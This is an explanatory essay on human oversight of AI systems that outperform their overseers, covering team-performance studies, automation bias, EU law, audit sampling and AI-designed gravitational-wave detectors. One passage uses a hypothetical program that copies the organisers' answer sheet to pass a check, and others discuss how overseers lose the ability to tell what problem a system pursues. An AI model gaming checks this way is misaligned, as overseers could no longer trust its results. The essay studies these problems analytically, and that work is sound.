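# Human oversight of AI systems that solve problems people cannot recognise or explain

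## What people need to know to oversee a problem solver

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that people judge what an AI system does and can correct or stop it. Usually this involves a *human in the loop*, who must approve what the system does or can correct or stop it. A bank employee who confirms a fraud alert before the bank freezes an account is in the loop, and so is an engineer who can shut down a software agent halfway through a job. The person or team with this responsibility is the *overseer*.

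Human oversight makes most sense when the overseer knows the job well enough to do it at least as well as the machine. But AI systems now work on questions their overseers could not answer, and sometimes on questions nobody has asked them. In those cases, it is less clear what the overseer contributes.

The phrase "human-in-the-loop" covers two different divisions of labour. In *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*, Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2024) distinguish them by who makes the decision. In one of their examples, people correct a program's bad video recommendations, and the program takes the corrections into account when it decides what to show. In the other, a physician prescribes oral steroids for a diabetic patient's injured knee, and an AI system suggests reconsidering because of the diabetes. The physician may change the prescription, or may reply that relieving the patient's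 acute pain matters more. Natarajan and colleagues would keep "human-in-the-loop" for the first case, where a system decides with human input. They would call the second "AI-in-the-loop", since a person decides with AI help and could carry on without it. They complain that much of the literature uses "human-in-the-loop" for both. This broad use does little harm to a discussion of oversight, provided it is clear in each case who decides.

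People can keep the authority to decide, though, after losing the knowledge that made it worth having. Natarajan and colleagues class fraud detection as a job for the machine, even though humans confirm what it flags. That seems right, because someone who confirms alerts without being able to assess them is not deciding much. The physician is in a better position because she knows that steroids are risky in diabetes, since they raise blood sugar, and how much pain the patient is in. Without that knowledge, she could still sign the prescription, but she would have no grounds for doing so.

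### Five things an overseer may know or lack

The knowledge an overseer needs comes in five parts:

1. That there is a problem. *Recognising a problem* means knowing that there is a question to be answered and being able to state it.
2. What would count as solving it. The test that an answer must pass is the *success criterion*.
3. Whether a given answer does solve it. *Checking an answer* means establishing that it meets the success criterion, with or without knowing why.
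4. Why the answer works. *Understanding an answer* means grasping this well enough to predict what follows from it and to use the idea elsewhere.
5. Whether the system is working on that problem at all. The *assigned problem* is the one people gave the system, and the *pursued problem* is the one its behaviour is in fact directed at.

People can have some of these without the others. In *A Tale of Two Sieves*, the mathematician Carl Pomerance (1996) recalls a school contest from around 1960 that gave pupils five minutes to factor 8,051, meaning to find smaller whole numbers that multiply to give it. Pomerance spent a couple of minutes looking for a clever way, gave up, started dividing by one number after another, and ran out of time. He understood the problem and the success criterion but did not have the answer.

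The factors of 8,051 are 83 and 97. Anyone who can do long multiplication can check this in under a minute, even if they could never have found the factors and don't know how anyone else did. The clever way to find them is to notice that 8,051 is 8,100 − 49, or 90² − 7². A difference of two squares, a² − b², always equals (a − b)(a + b), which here gives 83 × 97.

A reader who has followed that step can do more than confirm the answer. They can see that 9,991 is 100² − 3² and write down 97 × 103. They can also work out when the trick stops being useful. It is quick when the two factors are close to the square root of the number, but can be much slower than plain division when they aren't. For example, 2,041 is 13 × 157. Finding the right pair of squares means trying all forty squares from 46² to 85², whereas dividing by the primes in order finds 13 on the sixth attempt.

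This is roughly what philosophers of science mean by understanding. Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks hold that scientists understand a phenomenon when they have a theory whose characteristic consequences they can recognise without doing the exact calculation. Krenn and Champion (2026) adopt this account in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science* and contrast such understanding with an imaginary oracle that correctly predicts the result of every particle physics experiment. They write that the oracle would transform technology, but that scientists would still want to know how it arrived at its predictions.

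Being able to check an answer without understanding how it was found can have practical consequences. On 3 September 2026 Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, posted a 130-digit number followed by the words "divides RSA-260". RSA-260 is a 260-digit number from a list of challenges that the company RSA Security published in 1991. Each number on the list is the product of two secret primes, and the widely used RSA encryption scheme depends on such products being hard to factor. Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* pointed out that a single division was enough to confirm Lu's claim. But Lu gave no method beyond a remark about pencil and paper, and nobody could tell from the division whether someone had found a new way to break encryption. The magazine guessed that Lu had been trying primes more or less at random.

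That guess was wrong. Lu published the method six days later, and kjfriedo, in *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, a reader's news item on the Czech site Root.cz, summarised it. Lu had used a known algorithm, the general number field sieve, on graphics processors for about 4,900 processor-days, with AI coding agents helping to write and tune the software. There was no new mathematical attack. The factor had been equally certain all week, but only now could outsiders tell what followed from it. (The record did not last. According to Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, an Anthropic researcher beat it with the company's Claude model and idle graphics processors.)

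Factoring is a favourable example because finding the factors is much harder than checking them, though nobody has proved that it has to be. In November 2026 there were rumours that OpenAI or Anthropic had an algorithm that would factor large numbers quickly, but The Defiant's *Aaronson Qualifies Unverified AI Factoring Rumors* (2026) found no public confirmation as of 25 November. A fast algorithm would be very bad for RSA encryption, but checking the factors would still be as easy as it is now.

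Many problems have no such check. Herbert Simon's *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973) gives the example of chess, where "best move" has an exact meaning in principle but the calculation needed to find it is far too long for anyone to carry out. People know the success criterion but cannot apply it. Chess programs therefore maximise an approximate score, and the move with the highest score may still lose the game. People can also understand a solution before they can check it. Simon notes that Frank Lloyd Wright's roofs often leaked, and an architect who knows exactly why a roof should keep the rain out may still have to wait for rain to find out whether it does.

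A correct answer is also weak evidence about what the system was working on. Suppose two programs enter Pomerance's contest. One factors 8,051, while the other copies from the organisers' answer sheet. Both return 83 and 97 and pass the check. Both had the same assigned problem, but the second program's pursued problem was to match the sheet. ("Pursued" describes what the behaviour is directed at and doesn't imply that a program wants anything.) The difference would show only on a number missing from the sheet, and understanding the difference of squares perfectly would not help an overseer spot it from the answer alone.

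All these examples start from a question that somebody has already asked. A question nobody has asked has no success criterion, so an overseer has nothing to check an answer against. If a system answered such a question, the overseer might not notice.

### Problem finding and problem solving

*Problem finding* is deciding which question to ask and how to frame it, as opposed to answering a question already framed. Discussions of this distinction usually start with Simon's paper, which contrasts well-structured problems with ill-structured ones. According to Simon, a problem is well structured to the extent that it meets six conditions. The first is that there is a definite test for any proposed solution and a mechanical way to apply it. Most of the others require that the solver can represent in advance the situations that might come up, the available moves and the relevant knowledge, and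 that any model of the outside world is accurate. The last is that all this takes a feasible amount of computation.

Designing a house fails nearly all of Simon's criteria for a well-structured problem. The client mentions the size of the family and a budget, which Simon says the architect will multiply by 1.5 or 2. At that point there is no test for telling a good design from a bad one. The architect discovers the tests while designing. On reaching the heating, the architect remembers that the system must keep the rooms at 70 degrees when it is five below zero outside, and for a while has a well-structured problem to work on. Simon thought most real problems are like this, and that they become well structured only as someone prepares them for a solver.

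Simon also quotes a 1923 account of how the British navy designed a battleship, and the process sounds rather like oversight. The Sea Lords specified in general terms the speed, range, guns and armour they wanted. Specialists in engines, ordnance, torpedoes, signals and navigation then added their own requirements, and round-table conferences settled the conflicts. Some fourteen departments contributed before the design went to the Board for approval. The Board had the final say, but by then other people had supplied much of what anyone would need to judge the ship. Simon warns that in complex design generally, some appropriate criteria may never occur to anyone, in which case a product can fail to meet them despite passing every test applied.

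Whoever frames a problem also chooses much of the test for its solution. People who frame the problem themselves have therefore done a good part of the overseer's work before the system starts. If the system frames it, the overseer can confirm that the answer passes the test that came with the question, without learning whether the question was worth asking or the test was the right one.

Simon saw no obstacle in principle to a machine doing this framing. On his account, an architect alternates between solving small well-structured problems and drawing on a large memory that supplies new requirements and goals, and a computer could do both without any new kind of mechanism. Ting, Curtis-Trudel and Yao (2026), in *What Understanding Means in AI-Laden Astronomy*, use Simon's distinction but come close to the opposite conclusion. They grant that AI is increasingly good at well-structured tasks.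 But they argue that scientific breakthroughs tend to begin when someone recognises a phenomenon that existing frameworks cannot accommodate, and this seems to them to need more than recognising patterns inside established problems. Part of their evidence is what experienced researchers said about the AI tools of 2025, which are already out of date, and they leave open whether AI could eventually do this.

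Ting and colleagues also warn that scientists who hand over the daily work of solving problems may lose the expertise that problem finding requires, however good the tools are. An overseer in that position would gradually become worse at recognising problems.

People may also miss a question that a machine has found because of how they take in new information. Simon observes that any problem solver fits new information into the formats it already has, so that "the world as perceived is better structured than the raw world outside." Overseers are therefore likely to mistake an unfamiliar question for the nearest familiar one, even if no problem is completely beyond human understanding.

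### Scientists who only interpret

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang (2000) imagined an extreme case of this worry in *Catching Crumbs from the Table*, a one-page story in the journal *Nature*. (Black Gate's *Birthday Reviews* records that his 2002 collection includes it as "The Evolution of Human Science".) The story is written as an editorial in a scientific journal that has received no report of original research for 25 years. The leading researchers are now "metahumans", people whose genes doctors altered at the embryo stage and who share their findings through a digital link that ordinary brains cannot use. Human scientists have either left the field or turned to interpretation. Those who remain decipher rough translations of metahuman papers, take metahuman devices apart to see how they work, and monitor metahuman laboratories from a distance.

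People in this world have kept some of the five kinds of knowledge better than others. They can see that the devices work, and experiments have confirmed one decipherment of some ten-year-old papers on genetics, so they can still check some results, but they have lost most of their understanding. Their position is worse with the giant collider under the Gobi Desert. Outsiders can only argue about the puzzling neutrinos it emits, which they detect with another metahuman device whose operating principles they also don't understand. Anyone who plans to use one AI system to watch another faces the same difficulty.

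People who are less intelligent than a problem solver can still know what they need, and so can still find problems for it to solve. The editorial suggests, for example, that humans might look for a therapy to raise adult minds gradually to the metahuman level. This idea might never occur to metahumans, "whose advantages tend to make them unaware of our concerns."

The humans in the story, however, have no power to approve or stop metahuman research, and the editors are relaxed about this because goods are abundant and the two groups do not compete. Krenn and Champion, a physicist and a philosopher, believe that science is about to enter such a world, with AI in place of the metahumans. Unlike the metahumans, AI systems do have overseers, at least on paper, and this raises two questions.

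One question is whether oversight weakens as overseers lose these five kinds of knowledge, and which losses do the most damage. An overseer who can check every answer may manage well enough without understanding any of them, but one who is mistaken about which problem the system is pursuing may keep approving good answers while the system works towards something else.

The other question is whether the system can supply the missing knowledge by explaining it. Krenn and Champion propose building a Teacher AI that would explain machine discoveries at a level people can follow, answer their questions, and set exercises to check their understanding. This looks workable for a method, since students can test an explanation by trying it on a new case, as with 9,991. Explaining the problem itself may be harder, because people may lack a concept that the question depends on. And if they want to know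 which problem the system is really pursuing, the explanation comes from the system whose behaviour is in doubt.

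## Human and AI teams in which the machine is the better judge

An overseer can fully understand a problem and know what would count as solving it, but still be worse at solving it than the machine. For example, everyone understands the task of telling genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, and every review has a right answer, but most people do little better than chance. The overseer then has to decide when to overrule a system that is usually right.

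*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) examines how well such teams perform, using experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together on the same task. Of the 5,126 papers found, 74 qualified, and these contained 106 experiments and 370 usable comparisons. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so this is largely a study of humans in the loop.

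The analysis combined results from very different tasks using Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of the scores. Teams did clearly better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the better partner working alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The AI usually helped the people, but using only the better partner would have worked better.

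The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. Teams outperformed both when people were better (g = 0.46), but fell well short of the AI when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Teams also did worse than the better of the two alone on decisions, where they chose from a fixed set of options. They seemed to do slightly better when they created something, such as a text or an image, though that gain is based on 34 comparisons and could be due to chance. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference.

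Some of the loss may come from the method. Comparing the team with whichever partner scored higher is slightly unfair to the team, because the higher score is sometimes due to luck. That seems unlikely to explain a gap of 0.54. A more serious concern is that the finding may be out of date. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on supervising AI, points out that the studies from 2022 and 2023, taken alone, showed no overall effect in either direction.

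The loss has persisted, however. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the earlier analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find papers, read them and extract the data. Across 420 papers, teams again beat people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 comparisons that also measured the AI alone, teams again did worse than the better partner (g = −0.35, or −0.20 without the outlying experiments). The analysis included only peer-reviewed papers, so most of the systems are probably well behind today's. With better systems, the AI would be the stronger partner on more tasks, and teams in the earlier study lost most on tasks of that kind.

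### What it takes to overrule a better judge

Vaccaro and colleagues give the example of an experiment on detecting fake reviews. The AI alone was right on 73% of reviews, people alone on 55%, and people working with the AI on 69%.

Suppose there are 100 reviews. The AI gets 73 right and 27 wrong. Since a review is either genuine or fake, overruling the AI always either spoils a right answer or repairs a wrong one. So

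73 − answers spoiled + answers repaired = 69,

and people must have spoiled four more answers than they repaired. They might have spoiled four and repaired none, or spoiled fifteen and repaired eleven. It doesn't take much to lose four. Someone who chose which answers to overrule by drawing lots would do it in about nine attempts, because nearly three-quarters of those answers would have been right.

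Overruling the AI improves accuracy only when more than half of the overruled answers are wrong. With this AI, people have to find reviews on which it is nearly twice as likely to be wrong as usual. If it were right 95% of the time, they would have to find reviews on which it was ten times as likely to be wrong as usual. An overseer therefore has to be better at spotting the system's errors as it improves, even if the task stays the same.

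The people in this experiment had more help than the summary figures suggest. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) simulated the AI to control its mistakes. It was right on 19 of 20 ordinary reviews, but on only two of five very short ones and one of five with more than three exclamation marks. The researchers told all the participants who worked with the AI that it was 90% accurate. Some also saw a warning beside each review of the two difficult types, giving the AI's low accuracy on that type. The 69% appears to be the score of the participants who saw these warnings.

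Those participants could have done much better by accepting the AI's answer on ordinary reviews and giving the opposite answer whenever a warning appeared. This rule gets 19 + 3 + 4 = 26 out of 30 right, or 87%. The warnings did not significantly improve their accuracy on the flagged reviews. The participants did better than people working alone mainly because they followed the AI on the ordinary ones.

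Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are bad at a task are also bad at knowing when to trust the machine. In MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, Malone says that people who are better judges than the AI are probably also better at deciding whether to trust its answer or their own. Results from another task set by Cabrera and colleagues, identifying birds, fit this idea. People alone scored 81%, the same simulated AI scored 73%, and the two together scored 90%. The idea is still a hypothesis, and the bird task also shows its limits, because people who could tell two similar woodpeckers apart on their own did worse when they saw the AI's answer without a warning.

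In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied skin specialists using a real AI system rather than a simulated one. The 46 physicians each answered 16 dermatology questions, first alone and then after seeing the AI's answer with its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The abstract does not compare this with the AI's accuracy alone, but the published counts imply that the AI was right 644 times out of 736, or 87.5%.

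The same counts show how the physicians ended up below it:

| | Physician's final answer right | Physician's final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI right (644) | 577 | 67 |
| AI wrong (92) | 31 | 61 |

They avoided about a third of the AI's errors, and in exchange they got 67 questions wrong that it had right.

Patients would still be better off with the physician in the loop if the 31 errors physicians avoided were on average more than about 2.2 times as harmful as the 67 they added. Vaccaro and colleagues note more generally that people may be worth including if they prevent rare but very harmful mistakes. Few of these experiments test this, because most measure only accuracy.

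Giving a person the final decision is also only one way to combine human and AI judgement. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses that pooled the judgements of people and AI models. The mixed groups were more accurate than doctors alone or AI systems alone, because people and AI made different kinds of mistake, which partly cancelled out. So adding a weaker judge to a stronger one can still improve accuracy. But when judgements are pooled, the person's opinion is only one of several, and no individual can veto the result.

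### Automation bias, lost skill and fatigue

*Automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard evidence against it, is the usual explanation for poor oversight. It explains why overseers miss the errors they are there to catch, but not why a team does worse than its AI, because someone who accepted every answer would score the same as the AI. The team does worse when overseers also overrule good answers, and telling them to be more sceptical could easily lead them to overrule more of these.

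Training does not remove automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3%, against 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. No group worked without AI, so the trial cannot show whether the bad advice left doctors worse off than no advice.

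Other experiments compare people's judgements before and after they see AI advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples. In 67 of 560 assessments with AI support, they moved their estimate across a 25% threshold to the AI's side. These switches corrected a mistake 29 times and introduced one 38 times. Time pressure did not make harmful switches more common, but it made the resulting estimates less accurate.

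The skin specialists were better at resisting bad advice, except when it came with a plausible source. When the AI was wrong and a physician had started with the right answer, the physician kept that answer in 23 of 25 cases where no cited source seemed to support the AI, but in only 8 of 23 where one did. The numbers are small, but they suggest that citations may not make AI answers easy to check, because these physicians had looked at the evidence and it misled them. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, adds that people defer more as an answer becomes harder to verify independently.

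*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial with 72 doctors, tested a partial remedy. It put a traffic light beside each recommendation, showing how accurate three other AI models rated it, and told the doctors how well ChatGPT did on a benchmark. This raised their scores by 7.6 points. It seems useful, though the doctors were partly relying on other models to decide when to doubt the first one.

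Loss of skill is slower, and the evidence on it conflicts. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, discusses a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of doctors who perform colonoscopies. After their clinics introduced an AI detector, the doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into bowel cancer, in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it, down from 28.4% before. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload may explain some of the fall.

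Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, found no such decline. They followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using a detector. The experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more in 28.3% of examinations before this period and 27.2% after it. The less experienced doctors improved while they had the detector, but showed no lasting gain or loss once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. Because the study included so few doctors, the result for the experienced group is also consistent with a fall to about 23%.

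These doctors did colonoscopies themselves throughout. An overseer who only approves a machine's work gets much less practice and would probably lose more skill, but neither study tests that.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing AI agents weakens the abilities that oversight requires. These agents carry out long series of actions and periodically ask for permission. Users who face one request after another develop "approval fatigue" and stop reading closely what they approve. Experienced programmers rely on shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will do what its plan describes, or that code is correct if it passes its tests. They also do less of the work themselves, so they lose the knowledge they would need to step in. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called a similar problem an irony of automation, because operators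 become less prepared for a system's failures as the system becomes able to do more by itself.

Mitchell and colleagues also fear a feedback loop, because developers use human feedback to train models and careless approval could teach a model the wrong lessons. Their paper is a review and contains no experiment. Much of the evidence they cite concerns people who use AI for their own work, so concluding that supervising AI does the damage requires a further inference. Their proposals look sensible either way. They want developers to add deliberate pauses at important decisions, and employers to rotate overseers and give them regular practice at the underlying job.

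### What European law expects of an overseer

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act legally requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) describe the purpose of this oversight as reducing the risks that remain after technical safeguards are applied. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, watch for anomalies and interpret its output correctly. They must also stay alert to automation bias and have the power to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to intervene while the system is running.

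The Act originally applied these duties from 2 August 2026 to listed uses such as recruitment and policing, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as lifts. EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to postpone the duties, which now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 to the products.

Article 14 does not require the overseer to be as good at the task as the machine. The people who saw warnings in the fake-review experiment would have met many of its conditions, since they knew where the system was weak, could interpret its answers, and were free to override any of them. Their decisions were still less accurate than the AI's alone. Another condition is staying alert to automation bias, but the doctors in Pakistan still followed bad advice after 20 hours of training. Mitchell and colleagues criticise rules of this kind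 for barely addressing whether anyone can realistically do all this at each decision.

A human in the loop can also weaken the protection people get from other laws. Wilson, Swana and colleagues note in *Humanwashing* (2026) that some rights under EU data protection law, including the right to an explanation, apply only to decisions a machine makes entirely by itself. An organisation that adds a person to the process may no longer have to honour those rights, even if that person never changes a decision.

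### Redundant or empty checks

Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, think there is a more basic problem than tired or biased overseers. They study police forces, which are starting to use general-purpose language models to summarise evidence and sort incoming reports. They contrast this with older tools such as face-matching programs, which perform one narrow task with a measured error rate. The officer using such a program contributes something different, perhaps the knowledge that the suspect was in custody at the time, and does not need to repeat the comparison.

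Suppose that a language model summarises several reports about a child, and a supervisor reads the summary to decide whether to escalate the case. The model has done the analysis that an officer would otherwise have done. To find out whether it left out something important, the supervisor has to read all the reports, and then hardly needs the summary. Without reading them, the supervisor can judge only whether the summary seems sensible. That check may be worthless, because language models write sensible-sounding text even when they are wrong.

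This dilemma does not apply to every problem. Multiplying 83 by 97 confirms the factors of 8,051 without repeating the search for them. Even a summary can be partly checked without much work. The supervisor can look up a quoted date in seconds, which would catch an invented fact but not a missing one. A redundant check may also be worth the time if the aim is accuracy, since two independent readings can catch different mistakes. Relins and Birks would answer that police forces are buying these systems to save officers' time, and more careful checking reduces that saving.

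The best reply to them is that nobody needs to check every answer. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, in which people review results over days or weeks and retrain or redesign the system if necessary. A force that produced 7,500 summaries could have officers redo a random one in fifty from scratch. If those 150 checks found no serious errors, the force could be about 95% confident that fewer than 2% of all the summaries had one. It would still keep most of the time it had saved. Sampling would not protect a child whose case was among that 2%, but the force would know how much it was risking.

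Vaccaro and colleagues oversaw their own AI agents in much this way in the 2026 update. They checked samples of 30 papers at each stage by hand, and had a model from a different company check further samples. That model found no wrong figures in the data from 30 papers. By the same arithmetic, up to about a tenth of the papers could still contain errors, even if that model missed nothing. They describe their checks as a sanity check and call for larger, independent audits.

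But sampling works only if someone can tell which of the sampled answers are right. Suppose the auditors of the fake-review system didn't know which reviews were fake and had to judge for themselves, with the same 55% accuracy as the people in the experiment. If their mistakes were unrelated to the AI's, they would agree with it on only about 52% of reviews, and might scrap a system that was right on 73%. Cabrera and colleagues could measure the real figure only because they used reviews whose origin was on record. Redoing the work is a good test when the auditors are better than the system, but when the system is better, they need a success criterion that doesn't depend on their own skill at the task.

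Outcomes sometimes show whether a judgement was right. A biopsy can settle whether a growth was cancerous, even if both the doctor and the AI misjudged it by eye. But outcomes can come too late to help, and some are never known. For example, a police force that doesn't follow up a report may never learn that it should have.

Track records also require a known success criterion, and relying on them assumes that future cases will resemble past ones. People can make that assumption much too quickly. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists what looked like an AI system's ratings of mammograms. The first ten ratings were all correct, to make the system seem credible. Twelve of the next forty were wrong. On those twelve, even the most experienced radiologists gave the right rating only 45.5% of the time, compared with 82.3% when the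 suggested rating was correct.

Even the criterion for an acceptable police summary is in doubt. Relins and Birks point out that a summary can mislead even when every sentence in it is true, and that how much an omission matters depends on the decision someone will make using the summary. Two experienced auditors might therefore disagree about whether the same summary was acceptable. A police force could partly address this by listing what a summary of a child protection report must contain and scoring samples against the list, but the resulting error rate would be meaningful only for the listed items. Relins and Birks want police forces to stop using general-purpose models operationally until researchers have developed proper tests for particular police tasks.

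If people can neither test an answer themselves nor wait for its outcome, they have to judge it with help, for example by listening to two AI systems debate it. They are in a much stronger position when success depends on a quantity they can calculate with a trusted method, because they can then check every answer, even if they could never have found one themselves.

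## Gravitational-wave detectors designed by a search program

Physicists know what a gravitational-wave detector should do, and software can calculate how well a proposed design would do it. In *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023) ran a search program that found dozens of designs better than the best human ones, at least in simulation. They then spent months trying to work out why the designs were better.

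Gravitational waves are ripples in space that spread from violent events such as collisions between black holes. Each of the two LIGO detectors in the United States is shaped like an L, with arms four kilometres long. At the corner, a partly transparent mirror called a beamsplitter divides laser light between the arms. Mirrors send the light back, and the returning beams nearly cancel where they meet. A passing wave changes the length of one arm relative to the other, which disrupts the cancellation and lets some light through to a sensor. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work*, the change in length is less than the width of a proton.

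Because the signal is so small, a detector's sensitivity depends mostly on noise. Some noise comes from the light, because photons arrive irregularly and push the mirrors as they bounce off. The noise also varies with the frequency of the wave, so a good design for one kind of event may be poor for another.

### From a choice of layouts to a search over settings

There are far too many possible layouts to try them all. Krenn and colleagues estimate that ten mirrors and beamsplitters can be arranged in more than 100 million ways. Each layout also has settings, such as how much light each mirror reflects, that must be tuned before anyone can judge the layout fairly.

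The researchers got round this by describing a huge number of layouts as versions of one general interferometer (a device that combines beams of light to compare their paths). This general interferometer is a grid of cells, each containing either a beamsplitter or a device that routes light differently depending on its direction, with a mirror on each of the four sides. Light enters from three sides of the grid, and a sensor sits on the fourth. A mirror that lets all the light through has no effect, so a program can add or remove parts by changing numbers. With the right numbers, the grid describes LIGO Voyager, a planned successor to today's detectors. A three-by-three grid has up to 187 settings, and a five-by-five grid has up to 463.

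To guide the search, the researchers scored each design by averaging its sensitivity at 100 frequencies across the range of interest, as calculated by a simulator called Finesse. They subtracted points if the light was too strong for the mirrors or the sensor. They also limited the settings to values that engineers could plausibly achieve.

The search program, Urania, then worked as follows:

1. It filled a pool with thousands of designs. Some had random settings, and others came from searches for different frequency ranges.
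2. A thousand parallel runs each took a design from the pool, favouring those with better scores, and changed its settings slightly at random.
3. Each run adjusted the settings step by step in whatever direction improved the score, until it could improve no further.
4. If the result beat the original design, it replaced it in the pool, and the run started again with another design.
5. Meanwhile, other runs removed parts that had no effect on sensitivity and added the simpler designs to the pool.

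The search took about 1.5 million CPU-hours, or roughly 170 years on a single processor. The best scores stayed nearly flat for long periods and then jumped, apparently when the search reached a new strategy. Urania is a numerical optimiser, not a language model. It produces designs and scores but no reasons, so the physicists had to find those themselves.

To make the comparison fair, they also tuned more than 50 of Voyager's own settings for each frequency range. Any remaining advantage should then come from a better layout. The preprint gives these maximum gains in sensitivity:

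| Target | Frequencies | Gain over tuned Voyager | Gain over original Voyager |
|---|---|---|---|
| General purpose | 20–5,000 Hz | 4.2× | 6.8× |
| Black holes from the earliest stars | 10–30 Hz | 2.2× | 9.5× |
| Supernovae | 200–1,000 Hz | 4.0× | 5.0× |
| Aftermath of neutron star mergers | 800–3,000 Hz | 5.3× | 9.0× |

Average gains are smaller. The best supernova design, for example, is only 1.6 times as sensitive as the tuned Voyager on average. Even modest gains are valuable, because a detector that is twice as sensitive can detect sources twice as far away and so covers eight times the volume of space. The final version of the study appeared in *Physical Review X* in 2025. *Generative Optical Design*, a web page by Adhikari's research group, Caltech Experimental Gravity, reports that the study found more than 50 designs that beat the tuned Voyager. The best design for neutron star mergers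 would cover about 50 times as much space, because it is on average about 3.7 times as sensitive.

### What the physicists managed to understand

Adhikari told Quanta Magazine that the first outputs "were really not comprehensible by people". The team simplified them by setting each mirror to let through as much or as little light as possible, and keeping the change if it barely affected sensitivity. They then simplified three of the best designs further by hand.

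In the vast majority of the designs they examined, each arm has its own laser, whereas in LIGO a single laser feeds both arms through the beamsplitter at the corner. Each laser shines in through its arm's more reflective mirror, and the beams meet at the corner beamsplitter on their way out. Light then leaves the beamsplitter in two directions. If the two lasers are exactly out of step, the ordinary laser light has opposite signs in the two outputs, but the gravitational-wave signal has the same sign in both. A mirror across one output therefore makes the laser light cancel at the other output while the signal adds up.

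This arrangement responds to gravitational waves the same way LIGO's does, but it works with weaker lasers and has one fewer thing to control. The general-purpose design uses two 36-watt lasers, whereas Voyager uses one 152-watt laser. Synchronising two lasers precisely might be difficult with current technology, so the researchers suggest splitting the light of one laser instead. They also found that the layout resembles one the physicist Ronald Drever proposed decades earlier.

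The researchers could also explain part of the supernova design. It contains a short cavity between two mirrors that weigh only ten grams each, so the pressure of the light moves them noticeably. To find out whether this movement mattered, the researchers gave every mirror infinite mass in the simulator, so that light could not move them. The comparison showed that the moving mirrors amplified the signal about a thousandfold while adding little noise.

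Other parts took longer to understand. Quanta Magazine reports that it took months to work out why one design sent the light round an extra three-kilometre ring before it reached the sensor. The team concluded that the ring probably used a method of reducing quantum noise that Russian physicists had worked out decades earlier but nobody had tried in an experiment. Adhikari estimated that this idea would have made LIGO 10 or 15% more sensitive if its builders had used it from the start.

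In the 2023 preprint, Krenn and colleagues say that they could "conceptualize" several of the designs and connect them to known physics. Krenn sounds much less confident in the 2026 essay with Champion, where they write that half a year of analysis did not reveal the "underlying big picture", and that the team could calculate what the designs would do but "failed to understand why they worked".

These statements are compatible if the first is about parts and the second is about whole designs. De Regt and Dieks's criterion, that scientists can recognise a theory's consequences without exact calculation, helps to show the difference. People can therefore demonstrate understanding, and it doesn't depend on whether they feel they understand. It does depend on context, so a theory may be intelligible to some scientists and not to others.

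The two-laser layout meets this criterion. Someone who has followed the argument about signs can say what a mirror across one output will do, and can also see that a designer might leave both outputs open and use the light for something else, as two of the three simplified designs do. The physicists have the general theory for a whole design, since Finesse calculates with it. They apparently lack a simpler account from which they could work out, without running Finesse, why this combination of parts beats Voyager and how changes would affect it. They could test themselves by predicting which of two changes would worsen the design more and then simulating both.

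Simplifying a design can make it easier to explain but also make it perform worse. The researchers' simplified neutron star design has half the sensitivity of the original, so the version they can explain best is not the one with the record score. The sources may also disagree about the general-purpose design. The preprint attributes much of its advantage to a filter that lets the detector exploit the pressure of light on its mirrors, while Caltech Experimental Gravity's page says instead that the design broadens the range of frequencies the detector responds to. The page may just be imprecise, since its list of noise sources doesn't match the preprint's either.

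Researchers reached a fuller understanding of an earlier discovery made by a program. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of first-hand accounts, includes Krenn's description of a program that designed quantum optics experiments in 2014. The program had two crystals to work with, each of which could produce a pair of photons linked in three ways, so Krenn expected at most 3 × 3 = 9 combinations. The program found ten. After several days of discussion, Krenn realised that the extra combination was possible because the experiment left open which crystal the photons had come from. A 1991 experiment had used a similar trick, but nobody had connected it with this kind of problem. Krenn and colleagues could then apply the idea to many other cases by hand.

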